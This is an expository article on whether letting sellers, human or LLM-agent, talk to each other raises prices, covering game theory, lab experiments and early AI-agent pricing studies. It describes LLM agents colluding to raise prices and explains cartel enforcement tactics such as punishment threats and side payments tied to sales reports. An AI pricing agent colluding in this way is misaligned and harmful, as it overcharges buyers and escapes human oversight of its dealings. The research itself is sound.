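# Does letting AI agents talk to each other make them collude more?

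## What collusion is and how experiments measure it

Collusion is conduct by which sellers jointly keep prices above the competitive level, or output below it, at their buyers' expense. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) mentions an early example, a pact between Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples to restrict the sale of alum, made more than four centuries before the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited such pacts in the United States. To learn whether prices rise when sellers can talk, economists have for decades paid people to act as firms in the laboratory and compared groups that can send one another messages with groups that cannot. Since 2023 researchers have run the same comparison on LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) reads the market's history and chooses prices, quantities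 or messages.

The question has become practical because firms are starting to hand this work to agents. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) observed that language models now give businesses cheap tools to inform or automate price setting, and said firms might leave agents to set prices on their own. It also conceded that "the current reality may be modest". Four months later, a trade article from PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), described agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. An agent that negotiates has to be able to write to the other side, so it could also write to a competitor. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, which means people may not be reading the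 messages agents send each other.

Collusion is explicit when sellers put an agreement into words. In a 2016 case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Collusion is tacit when sellers arrive at high prices by watching and reacting to one another, without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Harrington imagines two booksellers whose managers each install a learning program to set prices, unaware that the other has done the same. After some experimenting, both programs settle on high prices. Harrington concludes that the booksellers have broken no US law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements to collude, and plaintiffs who have proved an agreement in court have almost always had evidence of overt communication. The CMA,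 by contrast, can remedy tacit coordination through a market investigation without proving an agreement.

Messages between sellers are usually cheap talk, meaning they are free to send, are not binding and do not directly change payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that messages still affect payoffs indirectly, because people respond to what they hear and their responses change payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same definition to language models. A message channel is any means by which sellers can send each other text or signals other than their prices and quantities. Experimenters may open it before the first market round (pre-play communication) or between and during rounds (in-game communication).

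### A duopoly worked through

Most of these experiments use one of two textbook markets. In a Bertrand market sellers choose prices, and buyers decide how much to take from each. In a Cournot market sellers choose quantities, and total supply sets the price. For the first experiment with GPT-4 agents, Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, built a Bertrand duopoly, a price-setting market with two sellers. The products are similar without being identical, so the dearer seller loses some of its customers and keeps the rest. Each seller's sales follow one rule:

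units sold = 1400 − 200 × own price + 100 × rival's price

Each unit costs 2 to make. Write p for a seller's own price and r for the rival's. The seller's profit is then (p − 2)(1400 − 200p + 100r). For a given r this is a hill-shaped curve in p, and its top lies where the slope, 1800 + 100r − 400p, is zero. That gives the seller's best price:

p = 4.5 + r/4

If both sellers follow this rule, their prices can settle only where p = r, at p = 6. This is the Nash price, at which neither seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Each sells 800 units at a margin of 4 and earns 3,200.

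Both sellers could earn more by raising their prices together. If both charge the same price p, each sells 1400 − 100p units, and their joint profit is highest at a price of 8, the monopoly price. Each then sells 600 units at a margin of 6 and earns 3,600. Buyers get a quarter fewer units and pay a third more for each. Neither seller can earn this much by raising its price alone. If one charges 8 while its rival stays at 6, it sells only 400 units and earns 2,400.

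The monopoly price of 8 isn't stable either, because each seller can earn more by undercutting the other. If one seller stays at 8, the other's best price is 4.5 + 8/4 = 6.5. At that price it sells 900 units at a margin of 4.5 and earns 4,050, while the profit of the seller still charging 8 falls to 2,700.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
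| Competition (Nash price) | 6 | 6 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Halfway | 7 | 7 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Monopoly price | 8 | 8 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Best cheat against a rival at 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 4,050 | 2,700 |

So each seller has reason to cheat in a market that meets only once. Repetition makes enforcement possible, meaning that rivals can react in ways that make cheating on a high price unprofitable. In a simple version that Harrington describes, each seller charges the high price until anyone undercuts it, and then all sellers switch to the competitive price for good. A seller who undercuts earns 450 more in that round (4,050 instead of 3,600) but 400 less in every later round (3,200 instead of 3,600).

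Which of these weighs more depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping to 8 forever is worth 3600/(1 − δ). Cheating once and living with the consequences is worth 4050 + 3200δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to 8 is at least as good when

δ ≥ (4050 − 3600)/(4050 − 3200) = 450/850 ≈ 0.53

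So a seller will not cheat if it expects the punishment and values 100 of next round's profit at 53 or more today. A low δ can reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be a next round. If a seller values all rounds equally but the market may close after any of them, δ is the chance that the market stays open.

The threshold depends on the punishment and on the price the sellers are trying to hold. A single round at 6 followed by forgiveness never deters cheating, because it costs the cheater at most 400 and cheating gains 450. Two rounds at 6 are enough if δ is at least 0.67. A lower collusive price is easier to hold. Against a rival charging 7, the most profitable cheat is to charge 6.25, which earns 3,612.50, only 112.50 more than the 3,500 from staying at 7. A permanent return to 6 deters this at any δ above roughly 0.27. Sellers who cannot sustain the full monopoly price may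 therefore still sustain a price well above the competitive one.

To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers convert prices to a common scale. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a price index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. In this duopoly the index is (price − 6)/(8 − 6), so a price of 7 scores 0.5. Some papers apply the same idea to profits, which can give a different score. At a price of 7, the sellers already earn three quarters of the extra profit available from collusion, so the profit score is 0.75. A price index above 1 also doesn't mean that sellers gain more from collusion. If both charge 10, the index is 2 and buyers are worse off than under competition, but each seller earns 3,200, the same as under competition.

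### Laboratory markets with people and with agents

The arithmetic above is the same whether or not the sellers can exchange messages, so measuring the effect of messages requires an experiment. Records of real cartels are a poor substitute because they cover only firms that chose to collude and got caught, and those firms had strong reasons to hide what they said to each other. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who can talk and records every message.

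Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran an experiment that has become a model for this kind of test. They placed 168 University of Exeter students in markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. In each period, every seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100 for an identical product that cost nothing to make. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 simulated buyers, and sellers who tied split the sales. Everyone in the market then saw all the prices. When chat was available, sellers had one minute before each pricing decision to message the whole group, and could write anything that wasn't offensive and didn't identify them; otherwise, they saw only prices. Students received £5 plus their profits, an average of £13.71 for about an hour, so they could earn real money by keeping prices high.

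Fonseca and Normann also had to make future profits matter to their students. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish cheating afterwards, so in theory the sellers cheat in that round. The threat of punishment then fails in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The students therefore played at least 20 periods, after which the market had a 5/6 chance of continuing each time. This chance works as a discount factor and is well above the 0.53 threshold in the worked duopoly, where at 5/6 a cheat would gain 450 but lose an expected 2,000. In the students' market, where the cheapest seller makes all the sales, the threshold is (n − 1)/n for n sellers. That is 0.5 for two sellers, exactly 5/6 for six and 0.875 for eight, so in theory groups of eight cannot sustain collusion at the monopoly price, with or without chat. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran a Cournot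 version in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, comparing groups of two, four and six quantity-setters with and without written cheap talk.

LLM agents get a prompt instead of an instruction sheet. Han and colleagues told each GPT-4 agent that it represented a firm, that its goal was to maximise its own profit, and that the game was not zero-sum. GPT-4 had no memory between calls, so the program included the last 20 rounds of prices, sales and profits in each call. Every 20 rounds, the program also asked each agent to revise its strategy using averages going back up to 400 rounds. In the version that let agents communicate, each round began with up to three exchanges on any topic.

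Other experiments vary the market and how much the agents can communicate. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, used a market in which five buyers post bids and five sellers post asking prices, with a competitive price of $90. Each agent had a store of memories and a scratchpad for plans, and each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it in the next round. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats a widely copied duopoly experiment in which the agents cannot message each other. They carry written plans and insights from round to round but never see each other's.

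These agents have no money at stake, and their patience is hard to measure. Han and colleagues' prompt mentions "several rounds" but doesn't state the probability that the game ends after each one, so there is no δ to compare with 0.53. Experimenters can give students a reason to care about future rounds, but they can only guess how much weight a language model gives those rounds.

### What a fair comparison needs

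A difference in price counts as an effect of the channel only if the two markets are otherwise the same. This is hard to ensure with LLM agents because the experimenter opens the channel by adding words to the prompt, and those words may change the agents' behavior on their own. Agrawal and colleagues never suggested that sellers use their channel to collude, but they expected capable models to take its presence as a nudge to do so. In the GPT-4 duopoly, only the talking agents were told that they could refine their "conversation strategy". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* addresses this problem by treating a message's strategic content, the presence of any text, and the attribution of that text as separate possible causes. A channel that carries only irrelevant text would be a useful control in a pricing market too.

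Prices in the silent market must also have room to rise. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, piloted a Bertrand duopoly and a double auction with the model GPT-6-Luna to see whether collusion persists once it has formed. Neither pilot gave a usable test, because fresh agents did not behave competitively by default. A comparison between markets with communication on and off can have the same problem. The silent GPT-4 agents settled at around 7, already halfway up the price index, so even a perfect cartel could have raised the index by only another half.

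The strength of the evidence also depends on how many markets the researchers ran. Sellers in one market react to each other for the whole session, so their choices are not independent evidence. Fonseca and Normann count each market as a single observation, so their 168 students yield 36 observations, six for each treatment. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without. The appendix to the GPT-4 experiment lists a single run with talk throughout. It lasted 1,200 rounds, but it is only one market, and a second might have gone differently.

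When there are few runs, researchers can make better use of them by branching, which means saving a run partway through and continuing it under different conditions. Han and colleagues saved a market of talking agents after 400 rounds and continued it twice, once with the channel open and once with it closed. Cahyono applies the same idea on a larger scale, saving 45 histories from a task in which agents check each other's work and resuming each one with a single factor changed. Because the branches share the same early rounds, luck in those rounds cannot explain a difference between them. However, branching measures the effect of closing a channel that the agents have already used, which may differ from the effect of never opening it. Fonseca and Normann faced a similar problem with human subjects, because the same students played with and without chat. Most groups started without chat.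 Six four-seller markets had chat only in the first half, and another six never had it.

Finally, researchers need to measure prices as well as words. Agrawal and colleagues had a second language model score each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, from 1 to 4, and separately recorded asking prices, trade prices and profits. Sellers without a communication channel still reasoned in cooperative terms, but after the first ten rounds they were not pricing above the competitive level. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have reported collusion that had not raised prices. The reasoning also doesn't establish why an agent charged what it did, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) treats such text as suggestive and does not call it a mechanism. Price data is limited too, since a high price doesn't show whether rivals would punish a seller for cutting it.

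## How messages that bind nobody can raise prices

In the worked duopoly, a seller whose rival charges 8 earns the most that round by charging 6.5, even if it has just promised to charge 8. A seller who plans to cheat can make that promise as easily as one who doesn't, so the rival has no obvious reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin accept that ignoring all cheap talk is always consistent with rational play. Speakers who expect to be ignored may as well say anything, which gives listeners a reason to ignore them. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave this way. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

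If sellers compete only once, a promise to charge 8 won't raise prices, because a selfish seller will charge less than 8 whether or not its rival believes the promise. If they compete repeatedly, whether a high price is profitable depends on what each seller expects the others to do, and messages can shape those expectations.

### Settling on one of many prices

Patient sellers in the duopoly can sustain any price from 7 to 8, or they can stay at the competitive price of 6 forever. Nothing in the market determines which of these prices they choose.

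Suppose two sellers have drifted to a price of 7 and would both prefer 8. A seller that raises its price first, without warning, earns 3,000 that round instead of 3,500, while its rival's profit rises to 4,000. If the rival follows in the next round, each then earns 100 more per round than before, so the leader needs five rounds at 8 to recover the 500 it gave up. If it discounts later profits, it needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 5/6 to break even. Fonseca and Normann gave their students the same 5/6 chance that the game would continue, which is enough only if the rival is certain to follow. At a δ of 0.9, a leader that would return to 7 after one failed attempt needs a 56% chance that the rival follows. The rival might take the increase for a mistake, or wait at 7 while it earns 4,000.

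A proposal that both sellers charge 8 from the next round removes this cost, because they can raise their prices together. To make the proposal, a seller only needs to prefer more profit to less and share a language with its rival.

Without messages, sellers have to rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues who want to eat together but haven't agreed on where. Both might think of the diner at the town's only railway station, even though three other places nearby are better. A short conversation beforehand would get them a better dinner. Sellers who settle on a round number or last month's price may likewise miss a more profitable price.

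Talk works less well when the sellers prefer different prices. A low-cost seller may want a lower collusive price than its rival does, and if each announces its own favorite, the messages don't settle which price to charge. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping aside in the same direction. More rounds of talk can resolve the conflict, though haggling may use up much of the gain.

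Sellers must also agree on more than a price. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, point out that collusion requires a contingent plan for how each seller will respond to what the others do. Theories of repeated games usually assume that players find such a plan. In experiments on much simpler coordination problems, people often fail to reach the outcome that is best for everyone unless something helps them coordinate.

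### Whether to believe a stated intention

Even a seller who agrees that 8 is the best price may hesitate to charge it, because it will earn only 2,700 if the rival charges 6.5. It needs a reason to believe what the rival says. Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that make a message about intentions credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what it announced. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the message is true. "I'm off to Eatery 2" has both properties when two people want to eat together.

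An invitation to collude is self-committing if the sellers are patient enough, but it usually isn't self-signaling. Suppose the duopoly is at the competitive price and one seller proposes that both charge 8. If it then charges 6.5, it earns 4,050 for one round before prices return to 6. It gains an extra 850 by lying and loses nothing later. Honest and dishonest sellers would both send the invitation, so the recipient learns little about which kind of seller sent it.

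The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection in 1990 with a story about two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will too. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag, so he has reason to agree to hunt stag whatever he plans to do. Aumann concluded that such an agreement conveys no information about what the hunters will do. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

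Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a form, and then both players chose. B was the equivalent of hunting stag. Charness used three sets of payoffs, one of them Aumann's multiplied by ten. With messages, 86% of pairs reached the better outcome, compared with between 13% and 21% without them, depending on the payoffs. The students were not honest in every game, however. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate, and only about one in ten of those did.

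Some evidence also supports Aumann's view. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found agreements fragile when each player strictly prefers that the other comply. According to Charness, when both players could send messages, they announced the riskier, better choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. Without communication, they made it 19% of the time. Messages more than doubled cooperation, but players still chose the safe option most of the time.

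The order of decisions may explain part of the difference. When Charness made senders choose their action before writing the message, the results moved toward Aumann's prediction and were not dramatically different from play without messages. Senders who have already chosen can no longer change their action to match the message, so they can only use it to influence the other player.

An invitation is also easier to believe when lying could leave the sender worse off. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation would be self-signaling if the punishment left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if the sellers had never tried to collude. A similar condition can hold for sellers who already collude tacitly. If both sellers charge 7 and one proposes 8, a lie earns the proposer 550 more in that round. If the betrayed rival then returns to 6 for good, the liar earns 300 less in every later round,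 so lying isn't profitable for a seller with a δ above about 0.65. Sellers who have already reached 7 without communicating may therefore trust each other's proposals more than sellers starting from competition.

### Threats and second chances

A seller that can send messages can explain in advance how it would punish cheating, which a silent seller can show only after somebody has cheated. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from a 1985 European Commission case in which Finncell, the joint sales organization of Finnish wood pulp producers, offered to respect the dominance of the Spanish producer ENCE in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere. Finncell would "reconsider their policy as to sales in Spain" if it heard of further prices below $360.

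For such a threat to work, the punishment must cost the cheater more than it gained, and the sender must be willing to carry it out. In Cooper and Kühn's two-period game, two sellers each choose a low, medium or high price. In the first period, a seller who undercuts a high-pricing rival gains 54. In the second, both sellers can settle on low, medium or high prices, which pay each of them 30, 90 or 120, and in each case neither can gain by changing its price alone. Settling on medium instead of high after a breach would cost the cheater 30, less than the 54 it gained, while settling on low would cost it 90. In theory, then, only the threat to charge low can support a high price in the first period.

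Carrying out the threat hurts both sellers. Farrell and Maskin (1989) observe that such a punishment is implausible if the players can renegotiate after a breach. In Cooper and Kühn's game, the cheater could propose that they ignore the breach and both charge the high price. Each would then earn 120 instead of 30, so the victim should agree. A seller who foresees this will cheat in the first period, and a rival who also foresees it won't charge the high price to begin with. By this reasoning, talking before the game should help sellers collude, but only if they can't talk again after a breach.

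The argument holds only if the punishment hurts the victim, and the sellers can choose one that doesn't. In the worked duopoly, they could agree that a cheater must charge 8 for one round while the victim charges 6.5. The victim then has no reason to waive the penalty, because it earns 4,050 instead of the 3,600 it would get by forgiving. The cheater earns 2,700 in that round and 3,600 per round afterwards. If refusing the penalty only postpones it by a round, accepting is worthwhile at any δ above roughly 0.78, and the prospect of the penalty is enough to deter cheating in the first place. Theorists call this kind of arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof, because there is never a point at which both sellers would rather switch to a different part of their plan.

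Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that nearly every two-player game with finitely many actions has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that wastes none of the players' joint gains, if they are patient enough. For price competition, Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, showed that weak renegotiation-proofness rules out every price except marginal cost in the standard repeated duopoly, but rules out no relevant outcome once prices come in discrete steps. Fonseca and Normann's students chose whole-number prices, and real sellers set prices in whole cents. The theory therefore gives no firm reason to expect that talking after a breach will lower prices, and collusion became more common when Cooper and Kühn let people talk at that stage.

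### Telling a cheat from a bad month

So far the sellers have been able to see each other's prices. In many industrial markets they can't, because each seller negotiates privately with each buyer. A seller in the duopoly might charge 8 and normally sell 600 units, but sell only 450 one month. Its rival may have cut its price to 6.5, or demand may have dropped by a quarter. If the seller punishes its rival with a price cut after every bad month, it can start price wars when the rival hasn't cheated, but never punishing lets the rival cheat freely. In the experiment in *Collusion with secret price cuts*, people colluded less when their information was imperfect than when it was perfect, and seemed to settle on the competitive outcome without using such punishments.

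The rival's sales figure would resolve the doubt. If demand fell, the rival also sold 450, but if the rival cut its price to 6.5, it sold 900. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes cartels that exchanged this information. In the early 1990s, five producers of lysine, an additive for livestock feed, set a sales quota for each firm. Every month they phoned or mailed their sales to Kanji Mimoto, an employee of Ajinomoto, one of the five, who compiled scorecards for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had fallen short.

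These purchases work as a tax on sales. In the worked duopoly, suppose each seller pays the other 2 for every unit it sells. If both charge 8, the payments cancel and each still earns 3,600. A seller that cuts its price to 6.5 sells 900 units and pays 1,800, but receives only 900 from its rival. Its profit falls from 4,050 to 3,150, which is less than it would earn by charging 8, so cheating is no longer profitable even for one round. This works only if sellers report their sales honestly. If the cheater claims to have sold 450 units, the same number as its rival, the payments cancel again and it keeps the full 4,050.

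Some lysine producers did lie. Ajinomoto, the firm that kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business". The cartel still largely succeeded. Harrington and Skrzypacz explain how firms might report truthfully even when nobody can verify the figures. In their model, firms are more likely to abandon the cartel when total reported sales are low, so underreporting saves a firm some payments but risks its future collusive profits. Firms don't overreport either, because a total above buyers' maximum possible demand also makes a breakdown more likely.

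The cost of this arrangement is that a genuine slump can also end the cartel. If slumps are common, there is too little future profit left to keep the reports honest. In the simplest version of the model, where total demand varies but doesn't depend on price, patient firms can collude if

average demand / (highest demand − average demand) > n − 1

where n is the number of firms. If every level of demand between the lowest and the highest is equally likely, three firms can cope with a peak up to three times the trough, and four with a peak up to twice the trough. For five firms, as in the lysine cartel, the limit is about 1.7. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic for commodities, whose demand rarely moves far without warning.

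Unverifiable sales reports can help firms collude even when accurate figures become public later. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2019) considers markets with such a delay. Early reports let firms correct an unexpected shift in market shares by handing customers back, so they need fewer price wars.

Competition authorities often allow firms to exchange total sales through a third party, on the theory that a cartel can't easily punish a price cutter it can't identify. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) examines that theory in a model of secret price cuts. The theory fails with two sellers, because each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. When there are more sellers, they can't tell from the total who cut the price. However, the threat of a breakdown in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model depends only on the total, and the sellers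 need individual figures only for the payments.

### Promises that people keep at their own expense

These explanations all assume that sellers care only about profit, but people also keep promises when it costs them money. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) showed this in a game that strangers played once, with no chance to punish anyone later. Player A could end the game with $5 each or trust player B. If trusted, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a 5/6 chance of $12. Without messages, 44% of B players chose the generous option. When B could first write A a note, 67% did. Notes from A to B had no such effect, which suggests that B's own promise made the difference.

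Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. In their model, B's guilt grows with how much B thinks A expects to receive. A promise raises A's expectations, and B knows this, so B would feel guiltier about breaking it. The same kind of guilt could stop a seller from cheating in the worked duopoly. Undercutting a rival at 8 earns the cheater 450 but costs the rival 900. If the rival fully expected its 3,600, a seller won't cheat, even in the last round, if it feels each unit of the rival's loss as at least half a unit of its own.

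Consistent with this account, B players who acted generously also guessed that A expected more of them. But the guesses could follow from the choices, since someone who intends to be generous may assume that others can tell. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations by switching partners. Pairs of students exchanged messages, and then half of the deciders got a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else and didn't know about the switch. The deciders could read the new partner's conversation, so they knew whether that person was expecting generosity. They were generous 73% of the time when they had made the promise to their partner, but only 54% of the time when the partner's promise had come from another student, even though they believed both groups of partners had similar expectations.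 This is strong evidence that people want to keep their own word, apart from any wish to avoid disappointing others.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment with a double-blind procedure that protected players' anonymity, and obtained statistically indistinguishable results, so people don't seem to keep promises merely because somebody is watching. But most of Charness's students in the prisoner's dilemma broke their promises. They had only marked a letter on a printed form, whereas the B players wrote their own notes, so the wording may matter.

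### What an agent needs for each of these to work

Agents can choose a price together, threaten punishment and exchange sales reports without having feelings. They need to understand the messages, work out how today's price affects later profits and give those profits some weight. Any capable LLM agent can do the first two. How much weight it gives to later profits is uncertain, and it may not carry out a threat that is no longer in its prompt or memory.

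Whether an agent believes a rival's stated intention depends on more than strategy. An agent that reasoned as Aumann did would ignore an invitation to collude, but Charness's students did well by taking messages at face value, and language models may pick up the same habit from text written by people. An agent's messages may deserve less trust if it settles on a price in its private plan before writing to its rival, like Charness's senders who had already chosen when they wrote.

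An agent that feels no guilt may still keep its promises. Vanberg's results suggest that a disposition to keep one's word can be enough, and a model could acquire one by imitating people or through training in honesty. A rival would benefit from kept promises whatever the cause, so a trait that makes an agent trustworthy to its users could also make it a more dependable partner in a cartel. An instruction to maximise profit might have the opposite effect by leading the agent to treat promises as a means to profit.

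Experiments could distinguish these possibilities. A seller has no strategic reason to charge 8 in a round it knows is the last, so an agent that does so only after promising to is probably keeping its word. Researchers could also borrow Vanberg's method and, after the messages, replace the rival with one that received the same promise from another agent. An agent that cares about its own promises should then be more willing to undercut the new rival.

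## How much talking raises prices among human sellers

Friedman (1967) ran the earliest oligopoly experiment with communication that Fonseca and Normann know of. Pairs of people who could communicate chose how much to produce, and they often settled on the output that maximized their joint profit. But Friedman ran no markets without communication for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of this came from communicating.

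In later experiments, talk did not always raise prices for long. Isaac, Ramey and Williams (1984) let sellers who posted prices talk face to face, and prices stayed higher. One-sided announcements, such as those studied by Holt and Davis (1990) and Cason (1995), typically lost their effect over time. A 2016 experiment by Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal compared the two kinds of communication, mainly in markets of two and three sellers. As Fonseca and colleagues summarize it, open communication led to near-monopoly prices throughout, while non-binding price announcements had a moderate effect, and only with two sellers. The largest effects therefore come from free conversation, in which everyone can propose, object and reply.

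### Two, four, six and eight price-setters

Fonseca and Normann's chat experiment measures the effect of free conversation in markets of different sizes. In the main sessions, students first played 29 periods in silence and only then learned that they could chat in the next 24. The competitive price was 0 (or 1, because prices had to be whole numbers) and the monopoly price was 100, so the price index is the selling price divided by 100. With 300 buyers and no costs, joint profit is 300 times the selling price.

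| Sellers | Selling price, silent | Selling price, chat | Gain in price | Joint profit per period, silent | Joint profit per period, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 15,120 | 28,050 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 1,800 | 24,390 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 750 | 19,500 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 330 | 16,560 |

All 24 markets had higher prices with chat than without. If chat made no difference and prices in each market were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of this would be about 1 in 17 million. Practice doesn't explain the higher prices either. Six four-seller groups played both halves without chat, and their average price rose only from 2.8 to 5.7. Another six had chat in the first half, before they had any experience, and averaged 89.0.

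Eight sellers who could chat charged slightly more than two who couldn't. A competition authority that looked only at the number of sellers would expect much lower prices in the eight-seller market.

The silent pairs did not settle on a middle price, even though their average was 50. Fonseca and Normann found that they virtually never coordinated successfully, and after the first few periods, no silent market of any size had a selling price of 100. In the larger silent markets, some sellers tried to lead prices upward. Sellers in groups of eight posted an average price of 29, but buyers paid an average of 1.1 because somebody always undercut. With chat, everyone charged 100 in the first period in 14 of the 24 groups.

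Chat raised prices most in markets of four sellers. Prices fall as sellers are added, with or without chat, but the silent price falls earlier. In the table, going from two sellers to four cuts the silent price by 44 points and the chat price by only 12, so the gain from chat grows. Going from four to eight cuts the silent price, by then almost zero, by another 5 points and the chat price by 26, so the gain shrinks. Pairs gain less from chat because they already earn decent profits in silence, and large groups gain less because they find it hard to keep an agreement.

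The temptation to cheat grows quickly with the number of sellers. If all sellers charge 100, each earns 15,000 in a pair and 3,750 in a group of eight. In either case, a seller who cuts its price to 99 while the others stay at 100 earns 29,700, which is roughly double in a pair and nearly eight times as much in a group of eight. Agreements to charge 100 lasted an average of 10.8 periods in pairs and 16.0 in groups of four, but only 4.3 in groups of six and 3.6 in groups of eight.

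One group of eight charged 100 for twelve periods before a seller cut its price to 99. The group agreed to carry on as before. At least one seller undercut in each of the next three periods, while the others threatened a price war and then argued about whether to start one. Two sellers eventually charged zero as a punishment, but this had no effect. The selling price averaged 38.4 over the remaining seven periods.

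Talking gave large groups a good chance of a very high price, but some still ended up competing, which the average prices don't show. In six-seller markets with chat, the standard deviation across groups was 42.9 points around an average of 65. With only six groups and prices limited to 0–100, at least one group must have averaged below 20 while another stayed close to 100. Four-seller groups were also polarized, selling at exactly 100 in about three quarters of periods and at 0 or 1 in about a tenth.

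The evidence that the gain peaks in mid-sized markets is weaker than the evidence that talk raises prices. With six groups of each size, the difference in gain between four sellers and two is only borderline significant (p = 0.055), and Fonseca and Normann could not distinguish the gain in groups of six or eight from that in pairs. They ask readers to treat the pattern as qualitative and don't single out four as a special number.

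Groups of eight also reached an average price of 55 with chat, although in theory they could not hold any price much above cost. Theories in which talk only helps selfish sellers choose among sustainable prices can't explain this. The students may have kept promises at their own expense, or they may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game as the theory assumes.

### Sellers who choose quantities

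Fonseca and colleagues repeated the comparison in a Cournot market, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. They recruited 180 people in Düsseldorf and assigned each market to silence or chat for the whole session. Sellers with chat had one minute to talk before the first period and 30 seconds before each later one. Each condition had nine markets of two sellers, nine of four, and six of six.

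The prices in this table are calculated from the average outputs. The monopoly price is 50.5 in every case, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, from 34 with two sellers to about 21 with four and 15 with six. The price index is therefore a fairer comparison than the price.

| Sellers | Price, silent | Price, chat | Price index, silent | Price index, chat | Gain in joint profit per period |
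|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 168 |
| 4 | 23 | 52 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 841 |
| 6 | 10 | 46 | −0.14 | 0.87 | 1,308 |

The silent markets resembled those in the price-setting experiment. Pairs got halfway to the monopoly price, while larger groups barely moved toward it. Silent groups of six produced slightly more than the competitive output. With chat, groups of four and six colluded far more successfully than in the price-setting experiment. Fonseca and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average output of talking groups and the monopoly output at any group size.

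As a result, the gain from talking kept rising with the number of sellers and did not peak at four. Fonseca and colleagues had predicted this from a simple assumption, that silent sellers compete fully and talking sellers collude perfectly. If a is the price at which buyers stop buying, c is the unit cost and n is the number of sellers, the market's joint gain is then

gain = ((a − c)² / 4) × ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

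The predicted gain in profit from talking is the monopoly profit, here 2,450, multiplied by the share of it lost to competition. That share is 1/9 with two sellers, 9/25 with four and 25/49 with six, so the predicted gains are 272, 882 and 1,250. The actual gain for pairs was smaller because silent pairs already colluded to some extent, and the gain for groups of six was slightly larger because silent groups of six overproduced.

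In the price-setting market, competition eliminates all of the monopoly profit regardless of the number of sellers, so under the same assumption the gain from talking would be the same for every group size. In practice it fell as groups grew, because large groups failed to keep their agreements. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that agreements survive cheating more easily in a quantity-setting market, because the victims lose less and so have less reason to abandon the agreement. When one of four price-setters undercuts the others, they earn nothing that period. When one of four quantity-setters cheats in the most profitable way, by raising its output from about 12 to 31 units, the others each still earn 383, down from 613.

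The games also differ in how patient sellers must be to sustain collusion. Quantity-setters can hold output at the monopoly level if their discount factor is at least 0.53 in groups of two, 0.61 in groups of four and 0.67 in groups of six, all well below the 5/6 chance that the experiment would continue. Price-setters in groups of six or eight had no such margin. Differences between the games may therefore explain much of the gap between the two sets of results, even before considering how people respond to betrayal.

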